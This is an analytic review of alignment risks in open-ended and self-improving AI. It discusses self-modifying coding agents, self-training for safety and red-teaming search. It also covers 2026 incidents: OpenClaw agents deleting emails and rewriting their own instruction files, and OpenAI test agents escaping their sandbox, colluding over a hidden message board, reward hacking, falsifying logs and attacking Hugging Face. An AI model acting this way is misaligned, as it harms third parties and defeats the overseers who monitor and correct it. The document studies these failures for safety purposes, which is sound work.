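In another test, models had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check the software first raised its refusal rate to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. These are the largest improvements in the study, but the instruction corrects an oversight in a fixed model, not a loss of safety over time.

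### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) comes closer to open-ended search than most of these agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system makes a change and then tests whether it helps.

It starts with one coding agent, a program wrapped around a language model with frozen weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive, so a mediocre design can still lead to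 a good one.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same throughout each experiment, so the gains came from the program around it, which acquired better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts and a step in which the system reviews its own solutions. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse.

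In the earlier system, a fixed, handwritten procedure still told each agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. On coding, it improved about as much as the earlier system. On held-out tests in two other fields, its score for predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 0.71, and its score for designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.372. The first agent scored 0 on paper prediction because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of that gain came from learning the format.

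The researchers then tested the part that proposes changes on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, it produced graders with a median score of 0.62, while the original version typically made no progress. So a system can learn something general about how to improve itself. The advantage seems to be mainly a head start, though. When the whole system kept evolving for 200 rounds, the version with earlier experience reached 0.64 and the version without it reached 0.61, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

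Both papers describe their safety precautions, mainly sandboxes and human oversight. In the Hyperagents experiments, the programs had limited time and computation and no general internet access, and the researchers logged every change and published the logs. Developers already contain and monitor language-model agents in much the same way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them, which may strain these safeguards or make them infeasible. They also acknowledge that hiding the final test doesn't stop a system from gaming the score it trains on.

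The hyperagents began, on their own, to keep notes in plain English, which could help an overseer as long as the notes remain accurate. In one, they recorded that a new version of the paper reviewer had overcorrected and was accepting 94% of papers. People can read such notes far more easily than changes in a network's weights.

The gains above are all in task performance, so they don't show whether the agent that solves 50% of software problems is more likely to comply with requests for malicious code than the earlier version that solved 20%. Shao and colleagues' result on workflows suggests that it could be. The systems are also less open-ended than they sound, because the language model, the tasks and the scoring all stay fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping parts of the search fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable, but they want future versions to generate their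 own tasks and change how they evaluate themselves. Those are the changes that would make the system hardest to oversee, because it would no longer be judged by a standard that people had chosen.

### Old test results that keep unsafe programs running

An archive of every working version is useful for search, but some of those versions may become unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do, partly with selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

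In these experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that must have permission before it acts. The original program is correct but costly to run, because it checks permission before every action. The model can save money by making the program reuse the last answer until the user's access token changes. A program with this shortcut passes all the tests. The researchers then add a rule that lets someone further up withdraw permission without changing the token. The program with the shortcut keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original still behaves correctly.

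Three language models each produced 24 series of edits. After the rule changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail by not doing work they had permission to do, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

In another 48 series, the system kept an archive and used scores to choose which program to run. Some systems continued to use scores from before the rule changed. In others, the researchers updated the scores with new tests.

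| Scores used | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, new combinations of events | Fully correct, new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the system didn't run it because the unsafe one had a better score from earlier. Refreshing the scores solved this completely on the main tests and almost completely on combinations of events the system hadn't seen.

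This failure resembles the expiring safety certificates that Sheth and colleagues described, except that their system's own output drifts, while here the rules changed after the program had passed its tests. A fixed, human-written program with the same shortcut would have failed too. Self-improvement makes the problem worse because the system keeps looking for new shortcuts and its selection method can retain them.

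Detecting a failure doesn't necessarily end it either. If the current program and both proposed replacements fail the safety tests, many improvement loops would reject the replacements and keep the unsafe current program. In tests starting from 42 programs that had already failed, both replacements also failed 6 times with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and 8 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going back to the original program restored safety in all of these cases, while keeping the current one never did. Going back was almost guaranteed to work, since the original was known to be correct under rules that hadn't changed. But a developer may not have such a version of a system that has been learning for months.

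Repairs also worked better when they started from the correct original program instead of the failed one. The first three editors in this part of the study (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) tried to fix the 42 failed programs directly, and 14 were still unsafe after six rounds. Only one was still unsafe when they edited the correct original instead. The difference varied a lot between editors and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

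Self-improvement was still beneficial with safeguards in place. With full testing throughout, or with a rule that restored an earlier version only if that version passed the current tests, every program ended up correct and cost on average over 43% less to run. That figure excludes the cost of testing, so a program that runs only a few times might not be worth optimising.

These repairs worked much better than those in Shao and colleagues' study, probably because the problem was easier to define. The researchers knew exactly which actions were permitted, so they could write a correct test. Nobody can write a comparable test for whether an assistant is honest or acts in its user's interests. The language model that made the edits also never changed. If it had been training itself, its own safety might have declined in the way Shao and colleagues observed.

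### Self-training that makes a model safer

Self-training doesn't always make a model less safe. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B train itself to follow a written statement of how it should behave. The model wrote pairs of moral and practical dilemmas based on the statement, together with criteria for judging the answers. The dilemmas in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had authorisation. The model also checked the tasks and rejected any that were too easy, which left 14,274 prompts.

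The researchers then trained the model in two separate ways. For supervised fine-tuning, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the text in view, and they trained it on the best one that complied with the text. For reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{criteria}}(x,y)\times R_{\text{text}}(x,y)$$

where the first factor is the share of the task's criteria that the answer meets, and the second is the share of the text's sections that it complies with. An answer that meets 80% of the criteria and complies with half the sections scores 0.4. The model did all the grading itself.

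All the training used single questions and answers, but most of the tests put the model in longer scenarios where it acted as an agent. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using tools. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in the role of an email agent about to be replaced and measures how often it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die. InstrumentalEval measures how often a model pursues goals such as avoiding shutdown.

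| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

The rate on Agentic Misalignment fell sharply, while the score on harmless tasks hardly changed, so the model was not simply refusing everything. Other methods reduced the rate less. Training the same model with a self-generated version of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written specification, lowered it to 11.6. Training on carefully selected outside examples lowered it to 27.2.

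Two further experiments suggest that the gains depend on how the model is trained and used. When compliance with the text was the only reward, the model became more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with an AgentHarm score of 26.7. When the fine-tuned model could not reason before answering, its misalignment rate rose from 3.8 to 38.4. The original model's rate without reasoning was far worse, at 84.0, but much of the improvement seems to depend on the model thinking about what it should do.

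SIGMA is good evidence that alignment training can carry over from chat to agents. That matters for open-ended systems that use language models, since these are usually agents too. It isn't evidence that the training survives further change, because the model was trained once and its weights were frozen when the tests began. SIGMA suggests more rounds of training as future work. It also mentions that models may recognise alignment tests, but doesn't measure how much that affected the scores.

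Absolute-Zero also wrote its own training tasks, but they were about code and its safety got worse, whereas SIGMA's were about how to behave and its safety improved. The models and tests differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that what a model practises matters more than whether it chose the tasks. A direct experiment would train a model with SIGMA, let it teach itself to code for a few thousand steps and then repeat the safety tests. Lasting gains would be better evidence of transfer than any result so far, and if the gains disappeared, developers would at least learn how often they had to repeat the safety training.

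Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAHOO* that they kept a model aligned over as many as 20 rounds of revising its answers, but their measurements are too inconsistent to rely on. They report that the process settled down on 173 of 189 tasks, which they give as both 27.5% and 91.5% (the second is correct). They say in one place that they calibrated their system on six tasks, and in another that they used 18. They also didn't run the model without their safeguards, so their results can't show whether the safeguards made any difference.

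### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Methods from open-endedness research can also improve the safety of ordinary language models. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for many different prompts that make a model misbehave. It keeps them in a grid, with a cell for each kind of attack. The search repeatedly alters a prompt from the grid, and the new version replaces the prompt in the cell for its kind of attack if it works better. The grid keeps the prompts varied, whereas a search for the single best attack would tend to find many variations on one trick. A single run can produce hundreds of prompts, which developers can use as training data.

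In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which includes this work, Samvelyan (2024) says the method has helped evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models. This is a developer's account of his own method, but it describes real use in a widely deployed product.

Rainbow Teaming is open-ended only in a loose sense. People choose the categories of attack in advance, so the search can find new attacks within those categories but can't add new ones. It also needs a lot of computation. Its success shows that open-endedness research can help work on language models, but it is little evidence about whether language-model research can help work on open-ended systems. The method could still be useful for both, because a search that keeps inventing attacks suits a changing agent better than a fixed list of test questions does.

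### Open-ended learners without a language model

All the changing systems in these experiments start from a language model, except the agent that kept learning in CoinRun, which didn't invent its own tasks. Two experiments in Samvelyan's thesis come a little closer to testing an open-ended learner of another kind.

A method called MADRID looks for situations on a simulated football pitch in which a strong reinforcement-learning agent plays badly. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and searches for the worst failures in each. One weakness it found involved offsides. Although the search is open-ended, the agent it tests is fixed, like a released chatbot.

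The other, MAESTRO, trains agents for two-player games such as car racing. It keeps choosing the combinations of track and opponent on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve, so the tasks get harder as the agent improves. The tests use Formula 1 circuits the agent hasn't seen, and measure how many races it wins and how much time its car spends on the grass. Staying on the road is a kind of safety, but it depends on driving skill, not on whether the agent has learned the goal its designers wanted.

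The missing evidence is a problem for people who expect alignment research to carry over to systems that keep changing. Their best results, such as SIGMA's, come from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it could understand a text about good behaviour and judge its own answers against that text. A learner that had only played games could do neither, so SIGMA's current method wouldn't work on it. Other methods, such as monitoring or rollback, probably would.

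Byrnes and others who doubt that language-model findings carry over face a similar problem. Their argument is strongest for agents that learn from reward without first learning from human text, but the evidence that safety declines under continued learning comes from language models. That evidence shows that habits learned from people can fade, but not how an agent that never had them would behave, or whether new methods would work any better on it.

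An inexpensive experiment on this could use CoinRun, a small game, with levels generated by a system like MAESTRO. Researchers could save the agent at regular intervals during training, move the coin each time and record whether the agent still went for it. They could then compare this agent with one trained for just as long on a fixed set of levels, and try the same repairs on both.

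## What deployed and frontier systems have shown in 2025 and 2026

Developers have added some features of open-ended systems to language models that people already use, or that AI companies use to build their next models. These systems mostly work with frozen weights on tasks that people set, but they train for longer, keep records between sessions, and in some cases edit their own instructions or help develop their successors. Several failed publicly in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether research on fixed models had prepared developers for this.

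### Training tasks that developers can't fully check

Developers still nominally choose the tasks and the standard of success, but long reinforcement-learning runs now contain so many tasks that developers don't always know what they have chosen. OpenAI described the problem in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. Unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors had made some tasks impossible to solve as intended, and the runs were too large for staff to find every fault. In May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access. It spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction.

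Agents also changed the environment other agents trained in. That month, some began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and others found the notes and added their own. The model mainly responsible for the later attack trained during this period, so it may have learned partly from situations that other agents had created. This is a small step towards open-ended learning, although OpenAI still supplied the tasks and rewards.

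### Two failures of OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that uses a language model to do tasks for its user, such as managing email. Sheth and colleagues cite two cases as early signs of the risks of open-ended AI.

In one incident, a user had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses the earlier part of a long session. The compressed version left out the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely.

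In the other case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file defining its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. Some add-ons for OpenClaw are designed to let agents change their own settings, prompts and memory without asking the user.

Sheth and colleagues rely on second-hand sources for both cases. The email story comes from a San Francisco Standard article by Julia Flynn, and the story of the edited file comes from a guide to agent permissions by the vendor CrewClaw. A vendor that advises people to set limits on their agents has some reason to choose alarming examples, so the edited file is the weaker case. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, so two stories don't show how common such failures are.

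An agent can lose an instruction without learning anything, if the software compresses the text that contains it. A developer could prevent this by keeping safety rules outside that text, or by making the email program require confirmation. But a test would reveal the problem only if it ran long enough to fill the model's context.

The agent's edit to the file is closer to the changes Shao and colleagues studied in self-evolving agents in the laboratory, because it lasts and affects everything the agent does afterwards. A test before release can't cover instructions the agent will write later. But an alert whenever the file changed would have been enough for the user to notice on the first morning, and it wouldn't have required new alignment research.

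### Claude's share of AI research at Anthropic

Models also help develop later models, and they have become good at the more routine parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models rerun the code behind published papers and check the results. Their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under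 close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4.

This rating is Anthropic's own, based on internal records such as Slack messages, and the company notes that its own models made the ratings. A later Anthropic report suggests that the agents still depend heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as those employees but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

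METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since provided some outside evidence. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes a METR study that ended in late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

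At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it. That would make it a self-directed learner, fairly close to Clune's AI-generating algorithm. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached this level. People still train each new model and test it before release, and tests designed for fixed models suit that stage well.

They are less suited to the roughly 30,000 agents that were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company relies on monitoring for these agents. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

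Chan, Padarath and colleagues had called for such measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They argued that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep up with automated research, or whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's figures give only a partial answer, because they measure computing power, which is an input and doesn't show whether safety research is keeping pace. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

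### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the attack was an unintended result of the agents' attempts to pass their tests, some of which were impossible.

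In August, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning meant for deployment. It later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

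OpenAI paused work again in September, this time halting other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

These decisions suggest that both companies saw a problem in how they trained their models, as well as in the models themselves. They could pause fairly easily because training happens in separate runs, and customers could keep using models already released. A company whose product learned continuously from its users would have a harder choice, since it might have to freeze or withdraw the product people were using.

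### What the investigations could establish

A well-documented incident is good evidence that something can happen. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. One incident is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part, but the proportion could be very different in another test.

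The investigation also had practical limits. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

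The two reports don't fully agree either. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The disagreement about the logs matters more, because anyone investigating a later incident will depend on similar records. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

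According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether the planned fixes address the causes. METR's own investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so the evidence about them comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident and was sometimes rewarded. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such rewards are a plausible cause of the later behaviour, but confirming this would require training a similar model without them and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared.

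Outsiders also hear mainly about incidents that companies notice and choose to disclose. In September, OpenAI described six cases of unexpected model behaviour and promised regular reports. These should help, but OpenAI still decides what to include.

### How far existing research anticipated the failures

Researchers had studied reward hacking for a decade before the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, the agents had a score to earn, and many of them couldn't earn it honestly, so they looked for another way. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that this may be the whole explanation, because a system that tries very hard to complete a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. On this view, mainstream work on agents and reward hacking was aimed at the right systems.

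Existing safeguards would probably have helped too, but OpenAI had switched some of them off to measure the models' full abilities. When it later tested models with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI obtained these preliminary results with hindsight, but they suggest that methods developed for language-model agents work on this kind of failure.

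Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unofficial message board. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the hacking tests but advised that the test didn't need to stop. To act on these signs, OpenAI needed better internal communication more than a new theory of open-ended systems.

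But there is also a good case that the usual tests miss failures of this kind. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up about 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they worked. A short test of one agent on solvable tasks could easily have missed this.

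The agents also did things together that they couldn't have done alone. Some risked their own scores on experiments to learn something useful for the others, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Sheth and colleagues had warned that individually safe components can cause harm together. These agents weren't entirely safe individually, since many were already trying to cheat, but working as a group made their cheating far more ambitious.

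OpenAI thinks this unofficial cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The overall rate stayed about the same, so a monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change.

In a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". Research on language models had identified the main failure years earlier, but OpenAI's tests and monitoring hadn't prepared the company for what many persistent agents would do together over several days.

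The agents' behaviour is only indirect evidence about open-ended learners. The agents had assigned tasks, and nobody rewarded them for novelty. They invented jobs and rules for one another, but mostly to serve the fixed goal of passing the test. Running a test also doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the group probably changed through the information its members shared, much as an agent with lasting memory changes through what it stores.

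An agent with no test to pass might not have attacked Hugging Face, because it would have had no scorer to fool. But a search that rewards novelty could still leave its sandbox, because everything outside would be new, as it was for Lehman and Stanley's robots outside the maze. Such a failure would also be harder to define. OpenAI could call its agents' behaviour cheating because it knew how they were supposed to solve the tasks. A search without a target has no intended solution, so its designers would have to decide in advance which discoveries were off limits.

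## Which approach may reach transformative AI first, and what division of effort that supports

How much alignment research open-ended learners deserve depends partly on how likely they are to reach transformative AI before language models do. It also depends on how well findings about one kind of system carry over to the other, since researchers who studied the wrong kind lose less if their findings still apply. Nobody can calculate either yet, but past progress gives some idea of the first, and a simple model shows how much the second matters.

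### Open-ended training without language models

The high point of open-ended training without language models is probably a pair of DeepMind projects in a simulated world called XLand. In the first, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), software generated both the landscape and the rules of each game, and training favoured games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current level. Each generation of agents also learned partly from the previous one.

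The final agents had played about 700,000 different games. They earned at least some reward on every test level that a human could solve, including games they had not trained on, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the second project, which produced the agent AdA. AdA's tasks had hidden rules that it had to discover by trying things. For example, touching two objects together might turn them into a third. AdA got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones. On tasks it had never seen, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players did.

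These results are impressive for agents trained without any text. But the tasks all involved moving coloured objects around a simulated room, and nothing AdA learned there would help it write a program or answer a medical question. Its progress also levelled off after about a month of training, possibly because there was little left to learn in the simulated world.

AdA also resembled a language model in some respects. It used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and its weights stayed fixed during the tests. It adapted through its memory, much as a language model picks up a pattern from the text in its context.

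### Language-model progress to late 2026

METR measures progress by a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in March 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

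The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. Scores rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate since 2024.

Both measures have important limits:

- METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. A correction in March 2026 also lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be little use for work that has to be right.
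- Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so a score of 167 doesn't mean a third more ability than 125.8. Its tables also differ slightly between editions.

Neither measure shows how far AdA is behind, because both use tests written for language models. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a fairer comparison because it puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, which is close to what AdA was good at. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best language model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

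No one has run AdA on this test, so a direct comparison is impossible. But agents trained on games no longer have an obvious advantage in learning new games quickly.

Some of language models' progress has come from learning by trial and error, on tasks that developers chose, rather than from imitating text. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and in the same year developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. This gives some support to the view that experience matters more than human data, but much weaker support to the idea that developers can do without human data altogether.

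### Forecasts that language models will fall short

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. A superhuman system should be able to discover things that no human knows, and people should be able to learn from its discoveries. Under their definition, a system that keeps doing this is open-ended.

The argument is fairly convincing, but it is nearly true by definition, and it concerns superhuman AI, a higher bar than transformative AI. A system that did most existing office work cheaply and reliably could be transformative even if nothing it produced surprised scientists. So Hughes and colleagues could be right about superhuman AI, and a language model that isn't open-ended could still become transformative first.

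David Silver goes further and sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. His best evidence comes from the board game Go. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that DeepMind's program AlphaGo became much stronger when it learned purely by playing against itself. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A gap of 1,300 points means the weaker program should win about one game in 1,800.

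Much of that gain probably came from changes other than removing human data. DeepMind's paper on the stronger program, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), also reports a rating of 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used a similar network and algorithm but started from human games. The version without human data was rated 5,185, so on that comparison, removing human data added about 330 points. This is still a clear win for self-play, and the program also discovered moves that human players had not considered.

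Results in Go may not carry over to other subjects. Go has exact rules, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the winner is always clear. Medicine and engineering lack these advantages. DeepMind's later programs for harder subjects mostly returned to learning from human examples. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, first imitated human players, and AlphaProof began with human proofs.

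Some recent evidence also counts against the claim that language models can't go beyond human knowledge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a few dozen are both new and correct, models that start from human knowledge can go beyond it. Silver could fairly reply that mathematics suits trial and error unusually well, and that reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the model's success.

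Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, is also sceptical of language models, but for different reasons. He called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He wants to build world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment and what effect an action will have.

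LeCun and Silver agree that language models aren't enough, but LeCun is not a supporter of open-ended learning. He has long argued that reinforcement learning should play only a small part in building intelligent machines, and that most learning should come from observation. If he is right, the first transformative AI might be neither a language model nor an open-ended learner, and alignment research on those two kinds of system would help only as far as its results transferred to a third.

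The Decoder names two other prominent sceptics, both formerly at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond language models. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation and thinks that models will remain limited until they can learn continuously.

The Decoder reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, disagree and think language models can still go a long way. This is a journalist's impression, not a survey, and is based partly on a public discussion between LeCun and Adam Brown of DeepMind. DeepMind's safety plan also assumes that the current paradigm will stay ahead, but it defines that paradigm broadly enough to include most open-ended learners.

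The number of researchers on each side is weak evidence about which approach will succeed first. Researchers who lose confidence in language models are more likely to leave the companies that sell them, and founders of new companies need to explain to investors why the old approach will fail. Those who stay have an interest in believing it will succeed. Benchmark results are better evidence, and so far they favour language models further trained with reinforcement learning.

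### Ineffable Intelligence's plan

Silver now has the money to test his view. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money. Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, calls this the largest seed financing (a company's first major investment round) in Europe so far in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

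Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia Capital co-led the investment with Lightspeed, describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent will learn from the consequences of its actions in an environment designed for it to learn in. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) adds that the company will put its models in simulations where they can learn from one another.

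This plan is stricter than the one Silver published with Richard Sutton in 2025, which allowed agents to use a language model to choose actions or predict their results. The stricter version has a clearer scientific purpose, because success would show that human data is unnecessary. However, the learner would have to rediscover language before it could read a textbook or take an instruction. Huang and Lin list language among the human inventions that a superlearner could rediscover and surpass. But a language that simulated agents invented would not be English, so the company would presumably need human data at some point to make the system useful to people.

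This is close to the worst case for alignment that Steven Byrnes described, an agent that learns only from reward and not from human text.

A published safety plan would therefore be particularly useful here. Neither Huang and Lin's announcement nor the one from Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, describes one. Investors seldom discuss safety plans when they announce a deal, so the omission is little evidence about what the company does internally. But the government is in a good position to ask for a plan, because Sovereign AI invests alongside the state-owned British Business Bank and offers the companies it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Another part of the government also pays for alignment research.

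Public accounts of the company also mostly cover its plans and resources. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, and *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product". In September it added six senior staff whom it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked on AlphaStar with Silver. The team is very strong, but Huang and Lin themselves call the timeline uncertain and the bet "genuinely contrarian".

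An agent that learned something valuable outside games without any human examples would be good early evidence that Silver's approach is more likely to reach transformative AI first than it now seems, even if the agent were far from superintelligent. For example, it might teach itself practical engineering in a simulator and then apply it to a real machine.

### Why money is weak evidence

Ineffable's $1.1 billion round is huge for a company a few months old, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Ineffable's round is about 0.15% of that. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion two months earlier, SiliconANGLE reports, and adding that would bring the share to about 0.3%.

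Market investment does not show that investors think language models are hundreds of times more likely to succeed.

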